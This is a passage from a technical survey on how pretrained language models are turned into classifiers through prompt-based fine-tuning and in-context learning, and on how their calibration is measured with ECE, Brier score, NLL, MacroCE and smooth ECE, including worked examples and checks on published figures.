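# Calibrating language models under prompt-based fine-tuning and in-context learning: methods and measurement

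## How a pretrained language model becomes a classifier with a confidence score

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of writing, without targeting any particular task. Classification is a narrower task that involves choosing one label from a short list, such as positive or negative, for an input such as a sentence from a film review.

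A pretrained language model can act as a classifier if the question is written as a text with a gap and the label is read off the model's probabilities for the gap. The probability of the chosen label serves as the model's confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Two common ways to set up such a classifier are prompt-based fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights so that it fills the gap correctly, and in-context learning (ICL), which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples before the question.

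### The models

Encoder-only models, such as BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), process a whole passage at once and learn in pretraining to restore masked words. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 (2020), process the input with an encoder and generate the output token by token with a decoder. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-3 (2020), GPT-J (2021), LLaMA (2023) and Llama-2 (2023), predict each token from the ones before it. Most general-purpose chatbots now use this design.

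A base model has only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model, such as Flan-T5 (2022) or Llama-2-Chat (2023), has been trained further on instructions with good answers, on dialogues or on human ratings. Much of the evidence on calibration comes from RoBERTa, T5, GPT-J and the LLaMA models, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

### Fine-tuning a model to fill a blank

A template wraps the input in a longer text with a gap. For example, the review "No reason to watch it." becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." A verbalizer maps each class to a word that could fill the gap, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Schick and Schütze (2020) developed this way of fine-tuning as pattern-exploiting training in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. They call the template a "pattern." Their verbalizer maps each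 label to exactly one word in the vocabulary, and no two labels share a word.

At the gap, the model computes a raw score s for every word it knows. The method keeps the scores of the label words, drops all the others, and turns what is left into probabilities:

q(negative) = exp(s_terrible) / (exp(s_terrible) + exp(s_great))

Training then compares q with the true label using the cross-entropy loss, −ln q(correct label). For a negative review, the loss is 0.22 if q(negative) is 0.8 and 1.61 if it is 0.2. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Because the loss never quite reaches zero, training keeps raising the model's confidence on examples it already gets right.

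Schick and Schütze extended this basic method. They added the ordinary pretraining loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. They also trained a separate model for each of several templates, used the ensemble to label a large pool of unlabelled text, and trained a conventional classifier on the result. With ten labelled examples from AG's News, a dataset of news items in four topics, the method reached 87.5% accuracy, while ordinary supervised training stayed at chance, 25.0%. With 1,000 examples the advantage on this dataset disappeared, and both reached 86.9%.

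Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, did without the unlabelled text. Their method, LM-BFF, fine-tunes RoBERTa-large on as few as 16 examples per class, and the review above is their example. They argue for filling a gap because it needs no new parameters. The model already has output weights for "great" and "terrible", whereas conventional fine-tuning adds a randomly initialised output layer, which for a two-class task on RoBERTa-large means learning 2,048 new parameters from 32 examples. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy rose from 81.4% with conventional fine-tuning to 92.7% with gap-filling.

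In the same experiment, using "good" and "bad" as label words gave 92.5% accuracy, about the same as "great" and "terrible". Even "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative reached 91.5%. Swapping "great" and "terrible", so that "terrible" meant positive, lowered accuracy to 83.2% and made it vary much more between training samples. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model arbitrary label words, but 32 examples are too few to overturn a meaning firmly established in pretraining.

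T5 follows the same procedure, except that its decoder generates the word that fills the gap. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-base and T5-base this way, with "bad" and "good" as the label words for SST-2.

Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, applied the approach to a newer encoder, ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters. They trained it to fill one masked answer word on 20 million instruction examples. After further fine-tuning on individual tasks, it matched or beat models with a conventional classification layer. The same training method gave noticeably weaker results with RoBERTa-Large, so findings from one encoder may not apply to another.

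### Putting examples in the prompt

In ICL, the review goes to a frozen decoder-only model such as GPT-J or Llama-2. The prompt is a single text in which each labelled example, or demonstration, follows a fixed format. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses "Input:" and a review, then "Sentiment:" and its label. In one of its prompts, "Subpar acting." is labelled Negative and "Beautiful film." is labelled Positive. To classify our review, we add it in the same format and stop after "Sentiment:", so the gap is now at the end of the text. The verbalizer consists of the words "Positive" and "Negative". Using two demonstrations is called 2-shot learning, and using none is called 0-shot.

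In-context learning computes no loss and updates no weights. The demonstrations affect the answer only as preceding text, so changing the pair of reviews or their order in effect gives a different classifier, with its own confidence in the same input. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models of 7 to 30 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations, drawing fresh demonstrations for every test input and averaging over ten repetitions. Its results therefore describe an average over many prompts, whereas someone who deploys a classifier will usually settle on one prompt, whose calibration may differ from that average.

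### From a whole vocabulary to two labels

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.08 to "terrible" and 0.02 to "great" for the gap in "It was ___." The other 0.90 is spread over "boring", "awful", "a" and thousands of other tokens. Dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.10, gives a two-class distribution of 0.80 for negative and 0.20 for positive, so the classifier predicts negative with 80% confidence. The formula for q above gives the same result because the total over the whole vocabulary cancels.

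Without the division it would be 8%. A model that is right on four out of five such reviews would then look absurdly underconfident.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call the sum over the labels the probability mass on answer choices. Raw confidence is the normalised confidence multiplied by this mass. Within one input the multiplication changes nothing about which label wins, so accuracy is the same either way. Across inputs it can change which answers look safest, as a second invented review shows:

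| | "terrible" | "great" | Mass on labels | Raw confidence | Normalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 8% | 80% |
| Second review | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 30% | 60% |

The second answer has higher raw confidence than the first but lower normalised confidence. A system that sends its least certain cases to a human reviewer would therefore send different cases depending on which measure it uses.

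The difference between the two conventions depends on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the probability mass on the answer choices for six models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, listing the choices in the prompt raised the mass from about 0% to 67% on average, even when the question was left out. With a lettered list of choices and one demonstration, the mass was close to 100% for every model, so the two kinds of confidence were nearly equal. The gap is widest for base models that receive neither demonstrations nor a list of labels.

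Fine-tuning does not necessarily shift probability from other words to the label words. A loss computed over the label words alone, like Schick and Schütze's, trains the model to make "terrible" more probable than "great", but not to lower the probability of "boring". Training a T5 model to generate its answer from the whole vocabulary also lowers the probability of words outside the label set.

Papers also differ in whether they renormalise the label probabilities. Zhao and colleagues rescale them to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues use the largest answer-word probability as the confidence, and their formula for it is the raw conditional probability. It helps to check which method each paper uses before comparing their calibration figures.

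Normalisation discards the probability the model gives to synonyms of the label words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that words expressing the same answer split the probability between them, so any probability that goes to "PC" is taken from "computer". In our review, "awful" and "dreadful" take probability that arguably belongs to the negative class.

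Wiegreffe and colleagues work out when this could change the answer. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their total would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. In general, the answer cannot change if the remaining probability is smaller than the first choice's lead over the second.

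The same arithmetic bounds the confidence. The normalised probability of "whirlpool bath" is 61%, and assigning all the leftover probability to one side or the other would put it between 55% and 65%. In the first review, "terrible" has a normalised probability of 80%, but with 0.90 left over, the range is 8% to 98%. An 80% based on a tenth of the probability is much weaker evidence than one based on nearly all of it, and a reader can't tell which it is from the normalised figure alone.

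### Labels that are not single tokens

Many real labels, unlike those discussed so far, are longer than one token. A masked encoder handles these badly because it fills all the masked positions in one pass. Clavié and colleagues therefore restrict every answer to one token and use letters such as "A" and "B" where no single word fits.

A decoder can score a label of several tokens by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes how this favors short labels regardless of the input, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. The usual correction is to take the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This overcorrects in favor of long labels, because the later tokens of a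 familiar phrase are nearly certain once the first has appeared, which raises the mean.

The same token probabilities can produce different predictions depending on whether a label's score is their product or their geometric mean, which normalises for length. In an invented example, "Sports" has probability 0.15, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.99. The product for "Business & Finance" is 0.099, so "Sports" wins with a normalised confidence of 60%. The geometric mean is 0.46, so "Business & Finance" wins with 76%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observed both distortions, one favouring shorter labels and the other longer ones, in Llama 3.1 (8B) on a dataset of Yahoo questions. Across eight datasets with five demonstrations, length normalisation by itself made little difference to average F1 score (a measure of classification quality), which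 rose from 54.2 to 54.7 for Llama and fell from 49.7 to 48.7 for Mistral 7B.

A cruder method scores each label by its first token alone. It can't distinguish labels that start with the same token, such as "very positive" and "very negative". Earlier work often avoided this problem by renaming the classes. LM-BFF, for instance, uses "great" and "terrible" for the two extremes of a five-point scale. Labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", from a dataset of banking queries, can't be renamed this way because they have no one-word equivalents.

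Many tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, so even a one-letter label can be scored in two ways. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on MMLU for 15 models, normalising the scores over the option letters in both cases. For Llama-2 7B, using the token with the space raised accuracy from 37.25% to 38.88% and lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.16% to 1.15%. Most models improved in both accuracy and calibration, though the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got worse. The experiment covers only models with public weights, because the method needs the scores of all tokens, which commercial interfaces do not expose.

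### Two meanings of "calibration"

In the literature, "calibration" can mean making a model's confidence match its accuracy or removing label bias, a model's tendency to favour some labels whatever the input. Zhao and colleagues use the second meaning. They found that GPT-3 gave the meaningless input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, and their "contextual calibration" rescales the label probabilities so that such an input gets the same probability for every label. They note in a footnote that this goal is distinct from aligning confidence with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their related-work section, where they list Zhao's paper and three later ones as work that uses the term "calibration" but aims at accuracy.

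A model can have label bias without being miscalibrated, or be miscalibrated without showing label bias. For example, a model might assign equal probability to both labels when the input is "N/A", yet classify every real review with 99% confidence and get only 80% of them right. It shows no label bias on that test but is overconfident by 19 points. Another model might answer "positive" to every review with 60% confidence. If 60% of the reviews in the test set are positive, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, even though its predictions are completely biased toward one label.

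Label bias and poorly calibrated confidence also have different remedies. Correcting label bias is meant to change which label the model predicts, so it can raise accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence, divides all the scores by one number and never changes the predicted label. A paper can therefore report large gains from "calibration" without having measured confidence. From here on, calibration means only the match between confidence and accuracy, bias correction means removing label bias, and recalibration means adjusting confidence after prediction so that it matches accuracy.

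## Measuring calibration

Calibration can only be measured over many predictions, because a single answer given 70% confidence turns out either right or wrong. Measuring it means grouping predictions, and the choice of groups affects the score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists 82 major metrics for classifiers and object detectors, but research on language-model classifiers mostly uses a few of them.

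### Calibrated confidence and calibrated distributions

A classifier has confidence calibration if, for every confidence c it produces,

P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c

This definition concerns only the winning label. Full calibration, which Zhang and colleagues call canonical calibration, covers the whole list of label probabilities q. For every list q and every label y, it requires

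P(true label is y | probabilities = q) = q(y)

Suppose a classifier gives 100 news items the same probabilities: 0.6 for world news, 0.3 for sport and 0.1 for business. Sixty of the items are world news, 10 are sport and 30 are business. The classifier has perfect confidence calibration, since it predicts world news with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. But its probabilities for sport and business are each off by 20 percentage points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a medical example of why this can matter. If a system puts the chance of a benign tumour at 50% and of an aggressive cancer at 10%, the 10% needs to be accurate too.

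Even with two labels, a classifier can meet one definition and fail the other. For example, a sentiment classifier might label 100 reviews positive and 100 negative, always with 80% confidence. If 90 of its positive answers and 70 of its negative answers are right, its accuracy is 80% and its confidence calibration is perfect. But the reviews to which it gives an 80% chance of being positive are positive 90% of the time, and those to which it gives a 20% chance are positive 30% of the time. It underestimates the probability of the positive label by 10 points in both groups, a label bias that a measure of confidence calibration will miss.

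Full calibration is rarely practical to measure, because grouping predictions by their whole list of probabilities leaves most groups empty or nearly empty, as Lane notes. Most papers therefore report only confidence calibration. Class-wise calibration is a compromise that checks each label's probability separately, and it would reveal the 10-point error in the sentiment example.

### Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

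The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the n test predictions into M bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. In each bin they take the share of right answers, acc, and the mean confidence, conf. ECE is the average of the gaps between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions n_m in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

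For a small worked example, take a model that labels ten film reviews. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which three are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which three are also right. The gap is 0.3 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, so

ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one point at (0.9, 0.6), well below the diagonal, and one at (0.6, 0.6), on it. ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions each point represents. The diagram doesn't show these weights, so it is hard to interpret without a histogram of the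 confidences. Lane recommends placing each point at its bin's mean confidence, because the bin's midpoint can mislead when predictions cluster at one end. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace these diagrams to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920 to check rain forecasts.

The diagram also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each confidence range, which ECE discards. Removing the absolute value from the formula recovers only the net direction, because the signed gaps add up to overall accuracy minus mean confidence, whatever the bins, so overconfidence in one range cancels underconfidence in another.

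A low ECE does not make a model useful. Suppose a second model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets the same six right. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the confidence is identical for every review, so nobody could use it to decide which answers to check.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c of each prediction and its outcome r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

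Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − r)²

In the worked example, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The ten predictions total 2.85, an average of 0.285. The model with a constant confidence of 0.6 scores 0.24, which is better.

Another version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all labels, not just the predicted one. For two labels this doubles the result, giving 0.57 and 0.48. Lane notes that modern usage divides the sum by the number of labels to keep the score between 0 and 1. Two papers' Brier scores can therefore differ by a constant factor only because they use different versions.

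The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test data:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln q(true label)

The NLL is 0.83 for the model with two levels of confidence and 0.67 for the constant one. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence adds at most 1 to the Brier sum but 6.9 to the NLL sum, and a wrong answer at 100% makes the NLL infinite, so a few mislabelled test examples can dominate the result.

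Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. Neither measures calibration alone. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups of predictions with different confidence. Uncertainty is A(1 − A), where A is the overall accuracy. Both models are 60% accurate, so their uncertainty is 0.24. Both have zero resolution, because the first model's answers at 0.9 are right no more often than its answers at 0.6, and the second model's confidence is constant. They differ only in reliability, which is 0.045 for the first model and zero for the second. This decomposition only works if several predictions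 share each confidence value. When every value is different, as is normal for a neural network, the reliability term equals the whole score and the other two cancel, so separating the terms requires binning the predictions.

### Confidence on right and wrong answers

A user may be more interested in two practical failures: rejecting right answers because their confidence is low, and accepting wrong ones because their confidence is high. Chen and colleagues measure these as

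CErr_pos = 1 − mean confidence on right answers

CErr_neg = mean confidence on wrong answers

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, average the same two quantities into the macro calibration error, or MacroCE:

MacroCE = (CErr_pos + CErr_neg) / 2

MacroCE gives the set of right answers and the set of wrong answers equal weight, so a few confident mistakes count as much as many right answers. Si and colleagues proposed it because they thought ECE favoured models with middling confidence. In their experiments on answering questions from Wikipedia, the model was right about a third of the time. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 27.1% to 4.0% but only reduced its MacroCE from 43.6% to 42.5%.

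The table adds a third invented model, which also gets six out of ten answers right. It gives two answers, both right, a confidence of 1 and the other eight a confidence of 0.5. Four of those eight are right.

| Model | ECE | Brier | NLL | CErr_pos | CErr_neg | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 and five at 0.6, three right in each | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.6, six right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
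| Two at 1.0, both right; eight at 0.5, four right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, yet its CErr_neg is 0.60 because its confidence always equals its overall accuracy, even when it is wrong. At 95% accuracy, its CErr_neg would be 0.95.

More generally, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a share 1 − c of its predictions at confidence c. Averaging over all its wrong answers gives

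CErr_neg = A − V / (1 − A)

where V is the variance of its confidence. The only way for such a model to lower CErr_neg at a given accuracy is to spread its confidence more widely, giving high values to answers that are likely to be right and low values to the others. This ability is called discrimination, and it is distinct from calibration. A high CErr_neg may come from overconfidence, from poor discrimination or from both.

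Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and reached 86.5% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 8.35% to 2.75%, but CErr_neg, the mean confidence on wrong answers, only fell from 84.12% to 74.22%. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy would also have a CErr_neg of about 74% if its confidence had a standard deviation of 13 points. The remaining high confidence on wrong answers could therefore be mostly a discrimination problem, which temperature scaling is not designed to fix.

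MacroCE is even further from calibration. Rearranging its formula gives

MacroCE = 1/2 − (mean confidence on right answers − mean confidence on wrong answers) / 2

Adding five points to every confidence leaves MacroCE unchanged. For the question-answering model, the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was about 13 points before temperature scaling and 15 after. Si and colleagues describe their goal as separating right answers from wrong ones as far as possible, and they call this an alternative view of calibration. But MacroCE isn't a proper scoring rule. A model gets the lowest expected score by claiming certainty for every answer with a better than average chance of being right and giving the rest the lowest possible confidence, which would usually make it badly calibrated.

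ECE and MacroCE can also rank methods in opposite orders. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared ways of prompting GPT-3 to answer questions. Having it pose and answer sub-questions first lowered ECE from 30.3% to 26.0% but raised MacroCE from 54.6% to 66.0%. The MacroCE figures call for some caution because another table in the paper gives a MacroCE of 106.3% for confidence that the model states in words, and MacroCE cannot exceed 100% if confidence lies between 0 and 1.

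### How the bins change the score

Wide bins hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half the predictions in it have confidence 0.82 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 75% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 13 points in each half.

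Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited test data, the binned error is never larger than the true error, whatever the bins, because averaging within a bin lets errors cancel but cannot create new ones. They also show that, for any choice of bins and any model whose confidence varies continuously, there is a distribution of data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. (They use a root-mean-square version of ECE, but the results hold for ECE as well.) No one can measure the true error of such a model without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. A model that can only output a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 10%, doesn't have this problem, since each value can have its own bin.

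They tested how much it matters in practice on an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling. On 25,000 images, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Reported errors may therefore be too low, particularly for recalibration methods with continuous outputs. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes the same problem for image classifiers whose confidences mostly fall into one or two of 15 bins. Fine-tuned language models that are nearly always above 90% confidence face a similar problem.

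One solution is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions rather than covering equal widths of the confidence scale. The bins are narrow where predictions are dense, so a model with mostly high confidence gets many bins near 1.0, but sparse regions may end up in one very wide bin. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. However, Si and colleagues saw little difference between the two in their question-answering experiments.

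The number of bins varies more. Zhang and colleagues use 10, and Chen and colleagues use 100 equal-mass bins, so their ECE figures would not be directly comparable even if they had tested the same models.

### Smooth ECE

Tiny changes in confidence near a bin edge can change binned ECE a lot. The constant model from the earlier example gives ten answers at 0.6 and gets six right. Suppose its confidence rises to 0.601 on the six right answers and falls to 0.599 on the four wrong ones. With a bin edge at 0.6, one bin then contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones, and binned ECE jumps from 0 to 0.48. ECE itself is also discontinuous, even without bins, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses exactly where.

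Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed, replaces the bins with overlapping weights. At each point t on the confidence scale, it averages the errors r − c of all predictions, giving more weight to those with confidence near t. It then adds up the absolute values over the whole scale:

smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K_σ(t, c) (r − c)| dt

The weight K_σ is a bell curve of width σ, which the method reflects at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside that range. Increasing σ adds smoothing and never raises the score. To avoid choosing σ arbitrarily, the method uses the one value at which smECE_σ equals σ, so a badly calibrated model gets more smoothing than a well calibrated one.

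For the model with five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6, smooth ECE is 0.15, the same as ECE. For the constant model it is zero, and moving the confidences by a thousandth as above raises it only to about 0.02. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the distance to perfect calibration, roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. These bounds are loose, but ordinary ECE has no comparable guarantee. On the data in their opening illustration, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and smooth ECE is 0.138.

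The method comes with a smoothed reliability diagram, a continuous curve that is thicker where there are more predictions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that such diagrams should also show sharpness, because two recalibration methods can have similar curves while one discards more of the information in the model's confidence.

Recent work on ICL has started to use smooth ECE, often alongside the Brier score, as *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) does. Smooth ECE removes the dependence on bin edges but not the effect of having few test examples.

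### How the size of the test set changes the score

With little data, ECE is too high. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the mean confidence by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so the chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose that n predictions fill M bins equally and that the model is right with probability p in each of them. A bin then holds n/M predictions, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)M/n). For a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore have an expected ECE of about

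√(2p(1 − p)M / (πn))

For p = 0.75, this gives the following values:

| Test predictions | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.15 | – |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The figures for 56 predictions in 10 bins and for 300 in 100 bins are rough, because each bin holds only a few predictions. In general, using ten times as many bins roughly triples the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, and using ten times as many test examples cuts it to about a third. Comparing ECE across test sets of different sizes is therefore risky.

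The smallest number in the table, 56, is the size of the validation set of CB, a dataset of short texts with three labels that Zhang and colleagues use. For LLaMA-30B with one to eight demonstrations, they report ECEs on CB between 0.181 and 0.312. If they tested on those 56 examples, the lowest of these ECEs would be only slightly above what a perfectly calibrated model could produce.

The chance component is largest when predictions fill all the bins equally. If all 56 predictions fall into two of the ten bins, M is in effect 2, and the expected score drops to about 0.07. With two labels, confidence can't be below 0.5, so at most about half of ten equal-width bins are used. Chance also inflates the scores of well calibrated models most, because it does not simply add to a real error. In a bin where the true gap is much larger than the random variation, the chance differences mostly cancel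 over repeated samples, and the measured gap is about right on average.

Kumar and colleagues recommend subtracting an estimate of the chance component. For the squared calibration error, an older correction from meteorology subtracts acc(1 − acc)/(n_m − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of test examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of linearly. ECE has no such simple formula, so they estimate its chance component by simulation.

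In the worked example, the correction lowers the squared calibration error from 0.045 to −0.015, so the ten predictions provide no real evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model would get three or fewer of five predictions made at 90% confidence right about 8% of the time. The ECE of 0.15 is correct for those ten reviews, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

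Choosing bins means balancing the errors that wide bins hide against the noise that narrow ones add. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits on the combined bias and find the number of bins that minimises them. In an experiment Lane cites, cross-validation on 5,000 predictions selected 14 bins, close to the 10 to 20 that researchers tend to pick by habit. For a small test set, Lane suggests also reporting the square root of the Brier score, because it varies less with the amount of data.

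### Averaging over prompts

To combine ICL results from different prompts, researchers can compute ECE for each prompt and average the scores, or pool the predictions from all prompts and compute one ECE. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every prediction, and is right 90% of the time with one prompt and 70% of the time with another. The average of the two ECEs is 0.10, but the pooled ECE is zero. Pooling never gives a higher score than averaging if the bins are the same, and it hides miscalibration that differs from prompt to prompt.

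Zhang and colleagues draw new demonstrations for every test input, which pools predictions across prompts, so a single fixed prompt may have a larger calibration error than they report. Averaging ECE over their ten runs makes the result more stable but does not remove the upward bias from a small test set, because every run has that bias.

### Two checks on published numbers

Papers often report accuracy (A) and ECE but not mean confidence (C) or a reliability diagram. Readers can still use simple arithmetic to learn more about the model or to find that the reported numbers are inconsistent.

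In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence can't be larger than the distance of accuracy from 1 plus the distance of confidence from 1. Averaging over the bins gives

ECE ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − C)

A model that is both accurate and confident must therefore have a low ECE. If the paper doesn't report C, the NLL provides a lower limit for it. The probability of the true label is never higher than the confidence, which is the highest probability of all, so the mean of −ln c is at most the NLL. Since the logarithm is concave, −ln C is no larger than that mean, and so

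C ≥ exp(−NLL)

For example, an accuracy of 95% and an NLL of 0.20 imply a mean confidence of at least 0.82 and an ECE of at most 0.23. This calculation requires an NLL that is averaged over test inputs and uses natural logarithms and the same normalised probabilities as the confidence. Lane's formula for several labels also divides by the number of labels, so an NLL computed that way must first be multiplied by that number.

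In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five models, including RoBERTa, on SST-2 and several other datasets. They report an ECE of 0.45 for RoBERTa on SST-2, and other figures in the same table imply an F1 score of about 0.94. Accuracy should be close to that, because the two labels are almost equally common in SST-2. The inequality then limits mean confidence to at most 0.61. The minimum with two labels is 0.5, so the model would have to give both labels nearly equal probability on most reviews while labelling about 94% of them correctly. That is possible, but it's hard to reconcile with their observation that fine-tuning raised confidence on both right and wrong answers.

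The number could instead result from using the probability of the positive label in place of the confidence. An accurate and confident model would then appear to have almost zero confidence on the negative half of the reviews, which alone would produce an ECE of about 0.47. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with RoBERTa's ECE of only 0.01 on AG's News, which has four labels.

The second check concerns direction. Let O be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones. Their sum is ECE, and their difference O − U is C − A. Solving for U gives

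U = (ECE − (C − A)) / 2

Since C is at most 1, U is at least (ECE − (1 − A))/2 even if mean confidence is unknown. A slightly different argument doubles this limit. Confidence can exceed accuracy in a bin by no more than the bin's error rate, so O can't be larger than the overall error rate, 1 − A. The rest of ECE must be underconfidence:

U ≥ ECE − (1 − A)

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-30B with one demonstration reached 93.0% accuracy on SST-2, with an ECE of 0.163. The simpler limit implies that at least 0.047 of this error is underconfidence, and the stronger one raises that to at least 0.093, which is more than half of the error. The first check also indicates underconfidence, since it limits mean confidence to 0.907, below the accuracy. Some of this underconfidence may come from using raw instead of normalised label probabilities.

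## What prompt-based fine-tuning does to confidence

Fine-tuning a model to fill a template usually raises both its accuracy and its confidence. Accuracy stops improving once the model has learned what it can from the training examples, but confidence can keep rising for as long as training continues.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

With two labels, the loss on a training example depends only on the margin z, which is the score of the correct label word minus the score of the other one:

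loss = ln(1 + exp(−z))

The slope of this curve is −(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct label. The slope approaches zero as q approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss at least a little.

Suppose a model labels every training review correctly with a margin of 3. On new reviews, the label it chooses always scores 2 more than the other one, and it is right 90% of the time. If further training does nothing but multiply all the scores by a constant, the predictions stay the same and the other quantities change as follows:

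| Scores multiplied by | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test confidence | Test ECE | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 90% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 90% | 98.2% | 8.2% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 90% | 99.8% | 9.8% | 0.60 |

The test loss is lowest at a factor of 1.1, where confidence is exactly 90%. Above that factor, the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises.

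The scores can keep growing in this example because the model gets every training review right. If it got some wrong, larger scores would increase the loss on those reviews, and at some point that increase would outweigh the reduction on the others. When all the margins are the same size, the loss is lowest where confidence equals training accuracy. A model that gets 90% of its training data right would therefore settle at 90% confidence, while one that fits its training data perfectly would approach 100%. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can easily fit 32 examples perfectly.

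*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why pretrained base models tend to be well calibrated while other neural classifiers often are not. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train classifiers care about accuracy and often continue after the test loss has started to increase.

### Chen and colleagues' six factors

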